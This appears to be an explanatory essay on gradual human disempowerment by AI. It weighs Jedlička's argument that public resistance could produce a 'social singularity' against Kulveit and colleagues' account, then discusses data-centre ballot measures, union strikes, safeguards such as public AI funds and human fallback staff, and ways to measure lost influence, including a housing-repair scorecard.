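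## Resistance, safeguards and ways to measure lost influence

People who see that they are losing influence can protest, strike or vote against whatever is causing it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment mostly leave out this resistance, and so describe a smoother decline than history suggests is likely. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argued in 2025 that manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses.

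Jedlička's central objection is that both accounts treat the public as onlookers and include only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when AI companies' profits pay for lobbying that raises their profits further. Negative feedback works against a change, as when layoffs lead voters to elect a government that taxes automation.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They expect such resistance to fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that they describe no strike or protest movement in any detail and rely heavily on AI-powered policing to explain why nobody revolts.

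### How a reaction could build

People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing a movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it.

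Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and most British trains still run on the width it chose. A law that requires human judges might last for generations, but so might a ministry's dependence on one company's AI software. Countries also start with different laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, and not to disempower everyone in the same way.

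People's emotional reactions to AI could divide them further. Some will become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI is restricting them and rebel. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems threatened. A child raised partly by AI could grow up with either attitude.

Jedlička thinks these reactions could add up to a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive and transforms society. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation doesn't qualify. A reaction that strong could prevent the technological singularity people expected.

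They could also have the opposite effect, since people who think AI's victory is inevitable have little reason to resist it. Jedlička concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The second concession makes his view hard to refute, because even a decade without unrest would be consistent with it.

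His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing Riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The labourers achieved this even though farmers had more workers than they needed in winter, when most threshing took place. They used force instead of withholding their work, and the courts hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia.

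### What organised opposition has won

In the United States, the most visible opposition to AI is to data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres. All but one of the results went against data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. A community in Wisconsin will hold a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the other measures were only advisory.

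Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The total for all of 2025 was at least $156 billion, according to its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. Developers have sued in response and won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The $130 billion includes delayed projects that may still go ahead, so it overstates what the opposition has stopped for good.

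The voters worried mainly about water, electricity, noise and land. Blocking a data centre slows AI just as much whether a town objects to the noise or fears losing control to machines, but a developer can satisfy a town that objects to the noise by installing quieter cooling. These votes are weak evidence that people will resist delegation itself, because they were not about whether AI should make decisions such as who receives benefits.

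Workers have confronted AI more directly. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas humanoid robots at its factory in Georgia, US, in 2028. In June 2026, its South Korean union was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protections against the robots, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. The union later struck for a total of 60 hours, and Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The dispute was also about pay, but it fits Jedlička's idea that people act on what they expect, since the robots were two years away and on another continent.

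In August the two sides reached a tentative deal that offered workers an extra 100,000 won ($72) a month, bonuses, and a promise to create 500 technical jobs in South Korea over two years. The company would also share information about new technology, as Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. The strike protected income and some jobs, but the deal apparently gave the union no veto over the robots. By the company's account, the union agreed that robotics was essential to Hyundai's survival.

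After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood studios agreed not to make screenwriters use AI and to tell them when material they received was AI-generated. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Its journalists still picketed in September 2026 because, their union says, copy editors and photographers have no such protection (Kaste, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*, 2026). Public-sector unions in Ontario also want AI terms in their contracts, but an arbitration ruling shows employers are resisting (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026).

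### If nobody needs the strikers

Hyundai's union could stop production of 55,200 vehicles only because people build them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. Collective bargaining gives them that power only while a strike hurts the employer. Kulveit and colleagues expect protests to weaken in the same way once governments depend less on people's cooperation.

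This argument applies less directly to the data centre votes, because the voters relied on elections and land-use law, not a threat to stop working. But officials and courts still have to enforce the results, which a higher level of government could override.

A simple model shows that AI could end up making every important decision if resistance weakens as AI's share of decisions grows. Suppose competition adds 2 percentage points to that share each year, while people who object take back a tenth of the decisions AI makes. The share stops growing at 20%, where people take back as much as competition adds. Now suppose resistance weakens as AI's share grows, so that when AI makes half of the decisions, people take back only a twentieth of them each year. The share then settles at about 28%. But if a war or a sudden advance in AI pushed it above about 72%, it would keep rising until AI made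 every decision.

| Added by competition each year | If resistance stays equally strong | If resistance weakens as AI's share grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Settles at 20% | Settles at 28%, unless something pushes it above 72% |
| 5 points | Settles at 50% | Rises to 100% |

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that people lose leverage at the same rate as they hand over decisions, which may not happen. But researchers could look for the difference between the two columns. If Jedlička is right, people should keep reversing decisions as AI's role grows, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, reversals should become rarer in the most automated places, even where people are just as unhappy.

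For example, researchers could compare strikes at highly automated ports with strikes at ports that still depend on dockworkers. They could see what Hyundai's union wins once robots build a large share of the cars. They could also check whether the data-centre bans survive lawsuits and whether companies build the same capacity elsewhere.

### Five safeguards

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The main safeguards each protect something narrower, such as people's income, their control over decisions or their leverage.

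Broad ownership of AI companies mainly protects income. A public fund could buy shares and pay everyone a dividend, but to pay each of about 340 million Americans $30,000 a year from a 5% return, it would need about $204 trillion. That is more than the entire net worth of American households in 2025, which was roughly $180 trillion. A much richer automated economy could make such a fund possible, but the fund would need to buy its shares before they rose in value.

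Governments could instead give the shares directly to citizens, as Russia did when it privatised state companies in the 1990s. Nearly every Russian received a voucher exchangeable for shares. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and financiers gained control of the companies. A ban on selling would prevent this. But whoever votes on behalf of the shareholders would control the companies, so citizens could receive dividends for decades without influencing what the companies do.

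Limiting what AI may do in chosen functions protects people's control over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI's ownership of assets. A limit can fail if it covers the wrong task. For example, a newspaper could keep AI from writing stories but still let it set the agenda by choosing which events reporters cover.

Limits also become harder to enforce as AI improves. Suppose a rule bars banks from letting AI approve loans, and a bank that secretly breaks it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $5 million. The expected fine is $500,000, so the bank has a financial reason to obey if breaking the rule would save it $200,000. If better AI raises that saving to $1 million, the bank has a financial reason to break the rule unless the government raises the fine or inspects more often. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard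 such limits mostly as "stopgaps".

AI representatives for citizens would also protect their control over decisions by helping them keep up. A representative could read a 400-page council budget, compare it with what a resident has said she wants, and send in her objections. But if 50,000 residents each sent ten pages, the council would need another AI system to read the 500,000 pages. It would also need a reason to care about the objections, since a representative can argue for its client but can't give her leverage over the council.

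Small errors could change the result of a vote if everyone's representative ran on the same model, because the errors could all favor the same side. Suppose 52% of residents want a library and 48% want a swimming pool. If representatives randomly misreport one resident in ten on each side, the library still wins with 51.6%. But if they misreport one in ten library supporters and no pool supporters, the library's share falls to 46.8% and the pool wins. A city could check for this by asking a random sample of residents directly.

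Another safeguard is to keep staff trained to take over, so that people can take decisions back from AI. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A city could likewise run a service without AI for a few days each year. Staff also need to understand what the AI has been doing, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues want AI output in law and science to be easy for people to understand.

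This safeguard costs money every year and may seem useless until something fails, so it is easy to cut. It can also fail because the service has grown. Ten clerks who once handled every application may still be excellent at the job but unable to handle the volume now that an AI system processes five times as many.

Slowing AI deployment helps people keep their leverage because their work stays necessary for longer. Legislators in 14 American states proposed moratoria on data centres in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. But companies can build in another state or get more work out of the computers they already have. If AI keeps improving abroad during a pause, firms may also replace workers all at once when the pause ends. So a delay is most useful if people use the time to set up other safeguards, such as buying shares for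 a public fund while they are still cheap.

Slowing down also postpones the benefits of AI, and a country that does it alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries whose people have the least influence could then have the most powerful economies. They conclude that limits on AI need international coordination.

### Measuring influence

People can tell whether a safeguard is working only if they can detect lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure it in the economy, culture and the state, but do not provide data for these measures.

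The proposed economic measures include AI's share of GDP, which statisticians would report separately from the shares of labour and capital. Others are how many major company decisions AI mainly makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. AI's share is hard to calculate. Suppose a firm produces $10 million of designs a year, but would produce only $3 million without AI and $1 million without its staff. Measured by the output lost without them, AI contributes $7 million and the staff $9 million, a total of $16 million, which is more than the firm produces.

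For culture, the proposed measures include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, how common and deep relationships with AI are, and how AI changes the way ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of whether AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively and invent new ideologies, because most existing tests cover science and mathematics. The content measure would be hard to apply to the many works that people and AI make together. It could also stay high if people wrote every popular song but an AI system chose which songs became popular.

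For the state, they suggest tracking how complex laws are, as a sign of whether people can understand them. But tax codes were hard to understand before AI, and a short, simple law can give an agency broad power. They would also examine AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how much elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

Measuring democratic influence also requires a baseline. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups wanted. They concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually wanted the same thing, so average citizens often got their way. Researchers who find little public influence in 2035 will need to show that there was more before AI.

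### A scorecard for housing repairs

Individual services may be easier to measure than a whole society. Suppose a city's public housing service receives 50,000 repair requests a year. An AI system reads the requests and proposes whether to send someone within a day, within a month or not at all. The city could keep a simple scorecard:

| Measure | Two years ago | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions AI initiates | 30% | 80% |
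| Share of those decisions people overturn | 9% | 2% |
| Time needed to run the service without AI | Half a day | Two days |
| Who can stop the system | Any of 12 shift managers | Any of 3 directors |

Every line suggests that the city is losing control, but each could mislead.

Measuring the share of decisions AI initiates gives every decision equal weight. If most of the 40,000 decisions AI initiated this year were about dripping taps, people may still be making all the difficult ones. The 30% from two years ago might have included a rule that mould is never urgent, which counts as one decision but affects thousands of tenants. The city could correct for this by giving more weight to decisions that cost more or could harm someone.

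An overturn rate of 2% means people changed 800 of the 40,000 decisions. The AI system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To find out which, the city could ask inspectors to judge 500 of the same cases without seeing the AI's proposals. If they disagreed with the AI in 50, or 10%, that would suggest about 4,000 questionable decisions a year, of which reviewers had changed at most 800. But inspectors also disagree with one another, and if two inspectors typically differ on 6% of cases, much of the 10% may be ordinary differences of opinion.

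The two days might cover only restarting the service without AI, not keeping up with demand. The city receives about 137 requests a day. If staff can sort only 60 a day by hand, the backlog grows by 77 a day and passes 2,300 within a month. Managers may also have run the test in summer, when few tenants need heating repairs, with experienced staff who are about to retire. A short time can also mislead if "without AI" only means switching to another company's AI system.

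The list of people who can stop the system shows who has formal authority. The three directors may never use that authority if stopping the system would leave tenants without emergency repairs in January. A record of when somebody last stopped the system and what happened next would help. The list may also leave out the software supplier, which could cut off the service in a contract dispute. A shorter list isn't always worse, since three directors who must answer to the council may use the power more responsibly than twelve managers who don't.

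The scorecard could become less reliable once managers have targets to meet. If managers had to keep the overturn rate above 5%, reviewers could make the required 2,000 changes by moving appointments by a day. The scorecard also leaves out tenants' leverage. If their rent pays for most of the repairs, tenants could pressure the city by withholding it together, whoever makes the decisions.
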